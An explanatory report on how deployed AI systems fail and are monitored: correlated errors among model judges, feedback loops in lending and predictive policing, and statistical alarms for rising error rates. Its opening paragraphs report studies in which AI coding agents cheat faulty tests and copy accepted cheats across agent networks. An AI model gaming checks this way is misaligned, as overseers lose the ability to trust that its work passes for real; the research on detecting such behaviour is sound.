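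An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that cheating can pass the check and how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the approval, so approval encouraged copying, but most agents copied the cheat even after the approval was overturned. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the code still cheated.

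The reviewer stopped the cheats from taking effect but left them where other agents could read them. This complicates the loss formula, which assumes that an error caught by the checks causes no loss. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread. A warning from an honest teammate helped, but mainly if it came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, and 82% copied one that the check had accepted.

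Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and seeing failures may have had the same effect in the networks. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

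Whether agents copy an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, which makes cheating more tempting than it is in most work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. The effect was much smaller when a new agent received only the first agent's notes: 39% compared with 32%.

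### When several systems make the same mistake

An operator might put three AI checkers behind a system instead of one. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of errors. If they all miss the same errors, they miss 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Of the lender's 200 errors a day, 0.2 would get through in the first case and 20 in the second. At $500 each, those errors would cost $100 a day in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

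Using checkers from different companies doesn't make them independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time.

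Three independent judges who are each right 92% of the time would have a correct majority verdict 98% of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the judges averaged 71% and the majority was right 68% of the time, so voting slightly reduced accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues express the loss as the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence:

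effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56, so they were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. For ten judges built from five smaller open models, ρ was 0.21, so they were worth 3.5. Combining leading and smaller models raises the effective number because their errors overlap less, but it also adds weaker judges. On the first set of pairs, a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone.

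Other studies since 2025 also found that language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

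The pattern also holds for numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models included GPT-4o, which is now old. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models making rough numerical estimates. By the formula above, 30 such models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

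Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often all the checkers fail at once. If each of three checkers misses 100 of 1,000 errors, and any two of them share 20 misses, the number of errors that get past all three could be anywhere from zero to 20. It is 20 when every pair shares the same misses, and zero when each pair shares a completely different set.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often language models all fail on the same problem. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). This rate limits the accuracy of any vote among these models, and of any system that picks the best model for each question, because neither can be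 right on a problem that all of them get wrong.

Shared errors may be less common when a task has many possible wrong answers. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model had made it. But the researchers judged only the 278 of those passages' 600 translations that an automatic score had flagged as unusual, so they might have missed cases where all four models made the same plausible mistake. In contrast, Chen found that joint failures on a set of graduate-level science questions became more common when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

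Operators can learn more from how often all their checkers miss the same error, measured on cases with known outcomes, than from the number of checkers or which companies made them. A different kind of check, such as looking up a booking in the database, also seems more likely than a second language model to catch an error the first one missed.

### People whom every system fails

Shared errors also affect people who deal with many organisations. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three refuse one good applicant in 1,000. If they wrongly refuse the same applicants, the figure is 100 in 1,000, although each lender's error rate is still 10%.

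Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an early large study of this effect by Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They examined 1.7 million data points from nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, covering 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the competing systems were all right or all wrong about the same case more often than expected. When one system became more accurate, it mostly helped people whom the others already classified correctly. In a separate set of 656 skin images, three models' results coincided more than expected for darker skin and slightly less than expected for lighter skin. Two dermatologists' results showed no such difference.

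Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none.

Some of those rejections are correct, because accurate firms would also agree about unsuitable applicants. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that shared rankings can help applicants on average, because firms fill about as many jobs as before and the people who get offers have more of them to choose from. The average gain doesn't help a suitable applicant whom every firm's model misjudges in the same way.

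### Predictions that change the outcome

A lender that retrains its model on last year's loans is using the results of its own decisions. The records lack outcomes for the people it refused, and its decisions may have changed the outcomes it did record. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the borrower more likely to default.

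Suppose 4% of a group would default at the lowest rate, and each extra percentage point in the lender's forecast raises the interest rate enough to make another half a per cent of the group default:

actual default rate = 4% + 0.5 × forecast

The lender starts with a forecast of 4%, then retrains each year so that its new forecast equals last year's actual rate. The table compares this case with one where the influence is stronger, with a multiplier of 1.2.

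| Year | Forecast (0.5) | Actual (0.5) | Forecast (1.2) | Actual (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 7% | 7.5% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 21.5% | 29.8% |

With the weaker influence, the forecast settles at 8%, because 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 8%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. With the stronger influence, the forecast climbs until everyone defaults.

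Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε (epsilon) limits how far the cases can shift when the model changes by a given amount. γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors, and β (beta) limits how fast that function's slope can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε × β / γ, so retraining settles whenever this multiplier is below 1. If the lender scores its forecasts by squared error, γ and β are equal and the multiplier is ε. With a multiplier of 0.5, the distance to 8% halves each year, from 4 points to 2 to 1.

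A stable model can still be a bad one. At 8% the lender's forecast is perfectly calibrated, so testing it on the lender's own records would reveal no error, yet the forecast causes half of the defaults. Its average squared error is 0.074. A forecast of zero would miss the 4% who default anyway, but its error would be lower, at 0.040, because fewer people would default. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the best one are guaranteed to be close only when the model's influence is small compared with the curvature of the loss.

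Retraining may also never settle. Suppose a navigation app tells drivers that a road will be clear, so they all take it and cause a jam. The retrained app predicts a jam, everyone avoids the road, and the next version predicts a clear road again. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates endlessly in the same way. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee that retraining will settle no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails. Large neural networks don't meet the curvature condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

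*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a newer, more encouraging result for models with strong influence. It assumes that the target includes a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a product that a system recommends. With a suitable penalty on complex models, retraining then converges to the direction of that signal, however large the model's influence is. This means the model learns roughly the right relative weights for the inputs, but it could still get the size of its predictions wrong.

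### The predictive-policing loop

Sometimes decisions change the records without changing the world. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police where past records show the most crime. In their simplest model, one officer covers two areas. Each day the software sends the officer to one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to its number of recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds there goes into that area's record.

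Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 11/21 of the time, or 52.4%. If the records start out equal, 52.4% of new crimes on record will indeed come from B. But once B has 60% of the records, it gets 60% of the patrols, and its share of new crimes is

0.60 × 11% / (0.60 × 11% + 0.40 × 10%) = 62.3%

When B holds 90% of the records, it supplies 90.8% of the new ones. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its overall share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run, all patrols go to B.

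With rates this close, the records take a very long time to approach their long-run split. If each area starts with ten recorded crimes, B would have roughly 56% of the records by the time A had 100, and about 76% after some four million records in total. Over any realistic period, early chance events affect the split more than the difference in rates does. If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate and start with one recorded crime each, every long-run split between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so the software does not tend toward an even split.

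The feedback loop sends all patrols to one neighbourhood sooner when crime rates differ more and old records expire, as they do in commercial software. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in two Oakland neighbourhoods, using police records as the starting data and estimates of drug use to set the crime rates. The neighbourhood with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

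Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the police go, so including them in the data weakens the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the neighbourhood with more crime about 60% of patrols, which is still more than its share of crime. This result assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every neighbourhood.

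One proposed correction for feedback in predictive policing is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, with more discarded where patrols are more frequent. Suppose patrols make 900 visits to neighborhood B and 100 to neighborhood A, and find crime on 10% of visits to each. Officers would record 90 crimes in B and 10 in A. The correction drops 90% of B's crimes and 10% of A's, which leaves nine in each. In simulations with the commercial program PredPol, this kept patrols fluctuating around the right split, although the results remained noisy.

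The simulations assume that patrols find crime at its true rate and don't deter it. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if recorded crime is skewed in other ways. The correction also needs at least some patrols in each area. Similarly, a lender that never approves a certain kind of applicant has no repayment records for that group to adjust.

### A loop in a chain of office tools

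Feedback can also run between different tools. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulated five AI tools in a doctor's office, which handled scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals. It measured how their errors combined, where a factor of 1 means the errors simply add up and a higher factor means they grow beyond that. The factor was 0.50 for documentation and coding together, because some of their errors cancelled out, and 1.01 for all five tools. It rose to 2.25 when referrals also fed back into scheduling.

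The simulation used 1,000 synthetic patients and error rates from published studies, so the 2.25 depends on the simulation's assumptions and wasn't measured in a real office. The comparison is still useful because the five tools were the same with and without the loop. A clinic that tested each tool separately, or all five in a row without the link from referrals to scheduling, would have missed the increase.

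## How can a deteriorating system be detected while it runs?

An operator can monitor the incoming cases or how many decisions turn out wrong. Tests on the incoming cases, known as drift tests, need no true outcomes and can produce a result the same day. But a change in the cases often does no harm, and a system can get much worse while its cases look the same. Tests on the error rate measure what costs the operator money, but they need true outcomes for at least some decisions.

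### Tests for changed inputs

One kind of drift test trains a second model to tell old applications from new ones. If the model does better than guessing on applications it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. Other drift tests calculate a distance between the two sets, then repeatedly shuffle applications between them to find how large a distance chance alone would produce.

With 10,000 applications a day, such tests pick up even trivial changes. Suppose the lender's self-employed share rises from 10% to 12%. Comparing one day's applications with 10,000 old ones would almost certainly detect this, although the error rate would rise only from 2% to 2.2%. But in a recession like the one described earlier, a drift test could miss a real problem, because the applications may not change.

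Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should go off only when risk has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chose beforehand. Their experiments also suggest that how a change looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. Moving the digits is arguably the mildest change to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 points they allowed. In a test on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

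A test that uses true outcomes can still fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Conformal test martingales check whether new cases could plausibly have come from the same source as earlier ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas built one that ranked each case by how badly the model had done on it, which should have made it sensitive to harm. In simulations, it responded similarly to harmless and harmful slow drifts. It also mostly missed a sudden shift that cut accuracy by more than 10 points when the shift came at the very start or after only 100 normal cases, because it had few or no normal cases to compare the bad ones with. Once enough bad cases have accumulated, new ones can look typical, and the evidence of a change starts to shrink.

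### An alarm for raised risk

The operator wants to compare the risk on the old cases with the average risk since launch, but knows neither exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use a cautious estimate of each, in a method later papers call supervised risk monitoring.

From the held-out set, the operator calculates *U*, an upper bound: the old risk has at most a 2.5% chance of being higher than this. From the true outcomes since launch, it calculates *L*, a lower bound on the average risk so far, and updates it as outcomes arrive. The chance that *L* is ever too high, at any point in the system's life, must also be at most 2.5%. The alarm goes off when

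L > U + tolerance

The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the system's whole run. Suppose the average risk has never gone above the old risk plus the tolerance. If both bounds are right, *L* is at most the average risk and *U* is at least the old risk, so *L* can't exceed *U* plus the tolerance, and the alarm can't go off. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has a probability of at most 2.5% + 2.5%.

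The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or what kind of shift occurs, but the bounds require independent cases and a known maximum loss per case. The lender could monitor dollars lost instead of errors, since a wrong refusal costs $100 and a wrong approval costs $2,100. A firm that doesn't know its worst possible loss can't do this, because one very large loss that hasn't happened yet could make any average meaningless.

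For the lender's held-out set of 10,000 cases, the simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin to the measured error rate:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here *n* is the number of cases and δ (delta) is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases and a δ of 2.5%, the margin is 1.36 percentage points. The lender measured an error rate of 2%, so *U* is 3.36%, and a tolerance of half a point puts the alarm line at 3.86%. The margin is more than twice the tolerance. If the error rate rose to 3.5% and stayed there, the lender would lose an extra $18,750 a day and almost certainly never get an alarm.

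The open-source library MAPIE includes a version of the method. Its worked example, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, uses a simple classifier with an upper bound of 8% and an alarm threshold of 13%. The monitor raises no alarm on 800 cases from unchanged conditions, but raises one after a sudden shift and after a slow drift.

### Why looking every day causes false alarms

The lower bound *L* has to hold at all times because the operator will check it repeatedly. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if the operator runs it once, on a number of cases fixed in advance. If the lender ran a fresh 5% test on each day's outcomes, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days (1 − 0.95^30). Pooling all outcomes to date slows the increase, since each day's test shares most of its data with the previous day's, but the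 chance still rises. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated up to 1,000 tosses of a weighted coin and computed an ordinary lower bound with a 10% chance of being wrong. The bound was wrong in about 10% of runs when they checked it once, but when they checked it continuously, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

One fix is to divide the 2.5% among the daily tests. If the lender allowed half of it for the first day, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on, the tests would become stricter so quickly that the Hoeffding margin would never fall below 4.2 points, even as data accumulated. The alarm would need an error rate above 8%, so the lender would never detect a jump to 5%. Dividing the 2.5% in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on would let the lender detect an error rate of 5% after about 300 days. Both divisions waste evidence because they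 ignore the overlap between the daily tests.

A better bound comes from thinking about gambling. Imagine a gambler with $1 who bets against the claim that the lender's error rate is at most 3.86%. The gambler's money is multiplied by 0.988 after each right decision and by 1.30 after each wrong one. If the error rate is exactly 3.86%, these cancel out on average:

0.0386 × 1.30 + 0.9614 × 0.988 = 1

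If the rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of *ever* reaching $40, however often anyone checks. Reaching $40 is therefore strong evidence against the claim. If the true error rate is 5%, the gambler typically reaches $40 after about 2,300 cases. To get *L*, the operator imagines one such gambler for every possible error rate and takes the lowest rate whose gambler hasn't yet reached $40.

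Podkopaev and Ramdas's version of this bound assumes that the risk stays constant after launch. For a risk that drifts, they use a different bound, which in their simulations was looser only when there were few cases.

### How long the alarm takes

Suppose experts re-examine 200 of the lender's decisions a day, chosen at random, and their verdicts are accurate enough to count as true outcomes. If the error rate is 5% from the first day, *L* has to come within 1.14 percentage points of it to pass the 3.86% line. By Hoeffding's formula this takes about 14,100 cases, or 71 days, but that formula is valid only for a single check. A well-tuned Hoeffding-type bound that stays valid however often the data are checked needs roughly a quarter more cases.

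The detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm, is much shorter for large problems. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the error rate and the line. An error rate of 10% would take about 490 cases, or less than three days. An error rate of 4%, double what the lender measured in its tests, would take about 916,000 cases, or 12 and a half years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds a similar pattern for a different detector, whose expected delay depends inversely on how much the risk has risen.

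Much of this slowness comes from the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, such as fair coin tosses with a variance of 0.25, but an error that happens 2% of the time has a variance of only 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Bounds that take the variance into account are tighter, and in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations they raised correct alarms more often and after fewer cases.

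Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give an approximate formula for the delay with such a bound, for a system that has been bad from the start:

cases needed ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ × gap − (−ln(1 − λ) − λ) × variance)

The gap is the distance between the error rate and the alarm line, and λ (lambda), a setting between 0 and 1, controls how the bound weights the evidence. For the lender, a variance-based upper bound lowers the alarm line from 3.86% to about 2.9%. With an error rate of 5% and the best λ, about 0.3, the formula gives roughly 1,000 cases before the alarm, or five days instead of 71. An error rate of 4% would take 14 days to detect instead of 12 years. The lender wouldn't know the best λ in advance, because it depends on a rise in the error rate that hasn't happened yet. Practical versions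 average over many values of λ, which slows detection somewhat.

All of these figures count days from when the outcomes become available. If the lender waited 90 days for repayment records instead of asking experts, each figure would rise by 90 days, and the lender would still have no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

### The trouble with a running average

*L* is a bound on the average risk since launch, so a long good record hides a new problem. Suppose the lender's software runs for 100 days at a 2% error rate and then jumps to 5%. After *d* more days, the average is

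(100 × 2% + d × 5%) / (100 + d)

The average takes 163 days to reach the old alarm line of 3.86%. Even then the alarm does not go off, because it depends on *L*, which is the average minus a margin. With Hoeffding's margin, the alarm comes about 340 days after the jump. The tighter bounds cut this to about 65 days, still 13 times as long as when the problem was there from the start.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk has been above a limit at any time, instead of on average. They use the gambler's fortune directly. This doesn't remove the problem on its own, because a gambler who bets at the same rate throughout 100 good days is practically bankrupt when the jump comes. In the lender's case, the gambler would need over 400 days to win the money back and reach $40. Timans and colleagues also found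 that the delay is longer when the change comes later.

Timans and colleagues address this by adjusting the bets. The gambler stakes nothing while the average loss is below the limit, and so loses little when the system is performing well. If the average covers the whole history, the bets resume too late, so they can instead use a window of recent cases. With a shorter window, the bets resume sooner, but they rely on less evidence, and false alarms become more likely.

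The tests used a detector of out-of-place images, with the share of such images rising by five percentage points every 200 steps, satellite photographs of buildings and land use that changed over several years, and readings from a naval gas turbine as it wore out. The limit and the allowed chance of a false alarm were both set at 10%. Tracking the average loss without any margin raised too many false alarms, while the gambling method stayed within the allowed 10%. In the image and satellite tests, it was also the fastest method to stay within that rate, though it was slower than the plain average.

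Another remedy is to start a new test every day and raise the alarm as soon as any of them does. A test that starts on the day of the jump includes no earlier good results that would delay the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this conversion, which rests on a theorem from 1971. The guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will eventually occur if new tests keep starting. The theorem guarantees only that the average wait for one is at least 1/δ days. If the lender wants no more than one false alarm in ten years on average, each test gets a δ of 1 in 3,650. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the alarm then needs about 2,270 cases, or 11 days, however long the system had run well before.

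| Method, with 200 checked decisions a day | Delay if the error rate is 5% from day one | Delay if it jumps to 5% after 100 good days | Extra loss before the alarm, after 100 good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average, Hoeffding bounds | 71 days | 340 days | $12.8 million |
| Running average, variance-based bounds | 5 days | 65 days | $2.4 million |
| New variance-based test every day | 11 days | 11 days | $0.4 million |

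The last column is based on the jump to 5% costing the lender $37,500 a day. A daily test would be a bad choice only if each false alarm were very expensive, for example if the lender stopped all lending while it investigated.

Averages over groups of customers can mislead in the same way as averages over time. In the earlier example, the error rate for self-employed applicants rose from 11% to 21% while the overall rate stayed at 2%, so a monitor of the overall rate would not detect the change. A separate Hoeffding monitor for self-employed applicants, with 1,000 of them in the held-out set, would need about 680 cases to detect it. That takes 68 days if the checked decisions include 10 self-employed applicants a day, or about a week if the lender deliberately checks 100 a day. Each additional monitor adds a chance of a false alarm. If twenty monitors are each allowed a 5% chance and all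 reach that limit, they produce one false alarm on average. A lender that wants a 5% chance overall therefore has to make each monitor stricter, which makes it slower to detect a real change.

### Monitoring with few true outcomes

Expert reviews are expensive, while automatic reviews cost almost nothing but are sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring. Another model predicts the true outcomes of many cases, and a few real outcomes show how far off the predictions are.

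Suppose the lender's experts check 200 decisions a day and an automatic reviewer checks all 10,000. The reviewer marks 6% of the other 9,800 decisions as wrong. Among the 200, it marks 13 (6.5%) while the experts find 10 (5%). It therefore seems to overstate the error rate by 1.5 points, and the corrected estimate is

6% + (5% − 6.5%) = 4.5%

The estimate is right on average however bad the reviewer is, because the reviewer's two figures contain the same bias, which cancels out. A bad reviewer only makes the estimate noisier. To limit the noise, Zhang and colleagues weight the reviewer's figures, using recent data to set the weight. With a weight of 0, the method uses only the experts' verdicts. The guarantee against false alarms is the same as before and needs no assumption about the reviewer.

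The automatic reviewer reduces the number of expert checks only modestly. If it catches 80% of the lender's errors and wrongly flags 1% of the lender's correct decisions, using it with the best weight cuts the variance of the estimate by about 60%, as if the experts had checked more than 500 decisions a day. But a corrected estimate for a single case can fall below 0 or above 1, and the bound has to allow for this wider range. With that allowance, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives about 800 checked cases at best, compared with 1,000 without the automatic reviewer.

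Their experiments show gains of a similar size. In each step, the monitor received one case with its true outcome and 15 without. For an image classifier under slowly increasing noise, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, and supervised monitoring at about step 800. For a small language model that began to receive questions too hard for it, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and supervised monitoring at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a better reviewer, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a weak model. These tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, five times the lender's, so a stricter operator would wait longer with either method.

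The correction works only if the cases with true outcomes resemble the rest. A lender that used repayment records instead of experts could measure the reviewer's errors only on approved applicants, so it would have no evidence that the correction holds for refused ones. It would have to approve some applicants at random and include their records.

### Monitoring without true outcomes

Sometimes the true outcomes never arrive, or arrive too late to be useful. Several methods then use the model's own behaviour to estimate whether its errors have become more common.

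*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to detect failures. Its method, D3M, trains a model whose last layer has a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, so an operator can draw many slightly different versions of the model. All the versions fit the training data reasonably well, so they should mostly agree on familiar cases. They have more room to differ on unfamiliar cases, which the training data constrain less.

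The operator repeatedly takes a random sample of, say, 50 held-out cases and records how often the main model and the version that disagrees with it most give different answers. These rates show the normal range of disagreement. In use, the operator measures the rate on 50 new cases and raises an alarm if it is higher than in 90% of the held-out samples. The method doesn't need true outcomes or the original training data, which matters to hospitals that can't keep patient records on every device.

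Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to do worse under the new conditions. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the decline. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, must keep the training data and retrain models while the system runs. The drift test trains a model to tell old cases from new.

| Dataset and sample size | D3M | Detectron | Drift test |
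|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 10 cases | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Heart disease, 50 cases | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Newly collected photographs, 50 cases | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals, 50 cases | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M was erratic on the heart data. Its detection rate fell to 25% with 20 cases, and with 50 cases the rate had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. The drift test reached 98% on the same data, so a plain test of the inputs can work very well when the inputs change and the change is harmful.

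In a larger test, models used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in the following years, and D3M raised few false alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did much worse when the researchers added patients of other ages, and D3M detected the decline about as well as the best alternatives.

Each D3M check is a separate test with its own chance of a false alarm, 10% in the three-dataset comparison. A lender that ran it daily at that setting would get a false alarm about every ten days. The theory behind D3M also assumes that only the inputs shift, while their relation to outcomes stays the same. Even under that assumption, Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M fails in some situations, however much data it has. If the main model is poorly trained, its versions may disagree so much on the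 old cases that their disagreement on the new ones doesn't stand out. The detection rate is then at most about the false-alarm rate.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use a model's uncertainty to detect deterioration. They study models that keep adjusting themselves to new data without access to true outcomes, and can therefore deteriorate even when conditions are stable. Suppose the lender's software was unsure about 5% of the held-out cases and got four of those five percentage points right. Later it is unsure about 10% of applications. If it gets at most four of those ten points right, at least 6% of all its decisions must be wrong. The method turns this into a lower bound on the error rate that holds at all times, and uses the same alarm rule as supervised monitoring.

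The assumption is slightly weaker, since the share of unsure but right decisions may grow as long as the share of confident errors makes up for it. In tests, the alarm sounded within 25 steps when images suddenly became very noisy. It did not sound on satellite photographs, where the risk rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed and was giving the same answer to every input. But for one family of self-adjusting models, uncertainty barely distinguished right from wrong answers, and the alarm failed under a severe shift until Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with another measure. In Zhang and colleagues' noisy-image experiment, the method raised no alarm during the test.

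Confident errors are especially dangerous because they can make a deteriorating system look more reliable. When the partner website began to send incomes in cents, the lender's software became almost certain that those applicants would repay. Its share of unsure decisions would fall, and so would the lower bound on its error rate.

Operators can also estimate accuracy from a detector of unfamiliar inputs, the approach that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used for image recognition. The detector makes mistakes of its own, and the operator has to correct for them first. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar applications and 5% of familiar ones, and today it flags 30% of all applications. The share that is really unfamiliar is then

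(30% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 29%

Suppose a lender's software gets 1% of familiar applications wrong and 11% of unfamiliar ones. If 29% of today's applications are unfamiliar, the lender can estimate by the evening that today's error rate is about 3.9%, before it learns any of the outcomes. But the 1% and 11% come from old data. If a recession has raised the error rate on unfamiliar applications to 16%, the estimate will still be 3.9% when the real rate is 5.4%.

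### What no method can detect without true outcomes

Two lenders could use the same software and receive exactly the same applications, with one in a region where the economy is steady and the other in a region where hotels are about to close and many of its borrowers will lose their jobs. Until the first payments fall due, both systems receive the same data and make the same decisions with the same confidence. Any method that uses only this information, however much of it there is, must give the same result for both lenders, so it either raises a false alarm at the first or misses the problem at the second.

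Each method that works without true outcomes therefore has to assume something that rules out one of the two lenders. D3M assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. The detector of unfamiliar inputs assumes that old error rates still apply. Schirmer and colleagues' method assumes that uncertainty is still related to error in roughly the same way, and they acknowledge that an operator needs true outcomes to check this.

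A few early outcomes can be more useful than a large amount of other data, even if they are imperfect. If the lender counted a missed first instalment after 30 days as a provisional default, it could learn of a jump in its error rate 60 days earlier than from its 90-day records. At $37,500 a day, those 60 days are worth $2.25 million. Some borrowers who missed the first instalment would catch up later, so the lender would have to compare new missed instalments with those in its old records, not with past defaults.

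## When should a system withhold a decision, and what error rate can be guaranteed?

Operators who monitor a system usually learn that its decisions have got worse overall only after some bad ones have taken effect. They can also prevent some errors case by case, by letting the system decide only the cases it is likely to get right and passing the rest to a person or another system. This is *withholding* (also called abstention, or a reject option). A system's *coverage* is the share of cases it decides itself.

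Withholding every decision would prevent all automated errors, but the lender would have to pay people to read 10,000 applications a day. It can instead look for the withholding threshold that costs the least, or choose an error rate it will accept and look for a threshold that guarantees it.

### The cheapest line

Suppose a review costs the lender $25 and a wrong decision costs $500. If the software has a probability *p* of being wrong about an application, deciding it automatically costs $500 × p on average. If reviewers never make mistakes, withholding it costs $25. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

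p > 25 / 500 = 5%

Under Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a system withholds a decision when the probability that the decision would be wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

Reviewers make mistakes. If they catch three errors in four, a withheld application still has a p / 4 chance of ending in a $500 error, so withholding it costs $25 + $125 × p on average. That is less than the average cost of letting the decision stand, $500 × p, when p is above 25 / 375, or 6.7%. If reviewers caught only one error in ten, the threshold would be 50%, and the lender would do better to let most doubtful decisions stand.

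Withholding a right decision can also cause a loss. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives the line from the payoffs of all four outcomes: acting on a right or a wrong answer, and withholding a right or a wrong one. Suppose good applicants who have to wait for a reviewer sometimes go elsewhere, which costs the lender an average of $15 for each right decision it withholds. With perfect reviewers, the line then moves from 5% to 40 / 515, or 7.8%.

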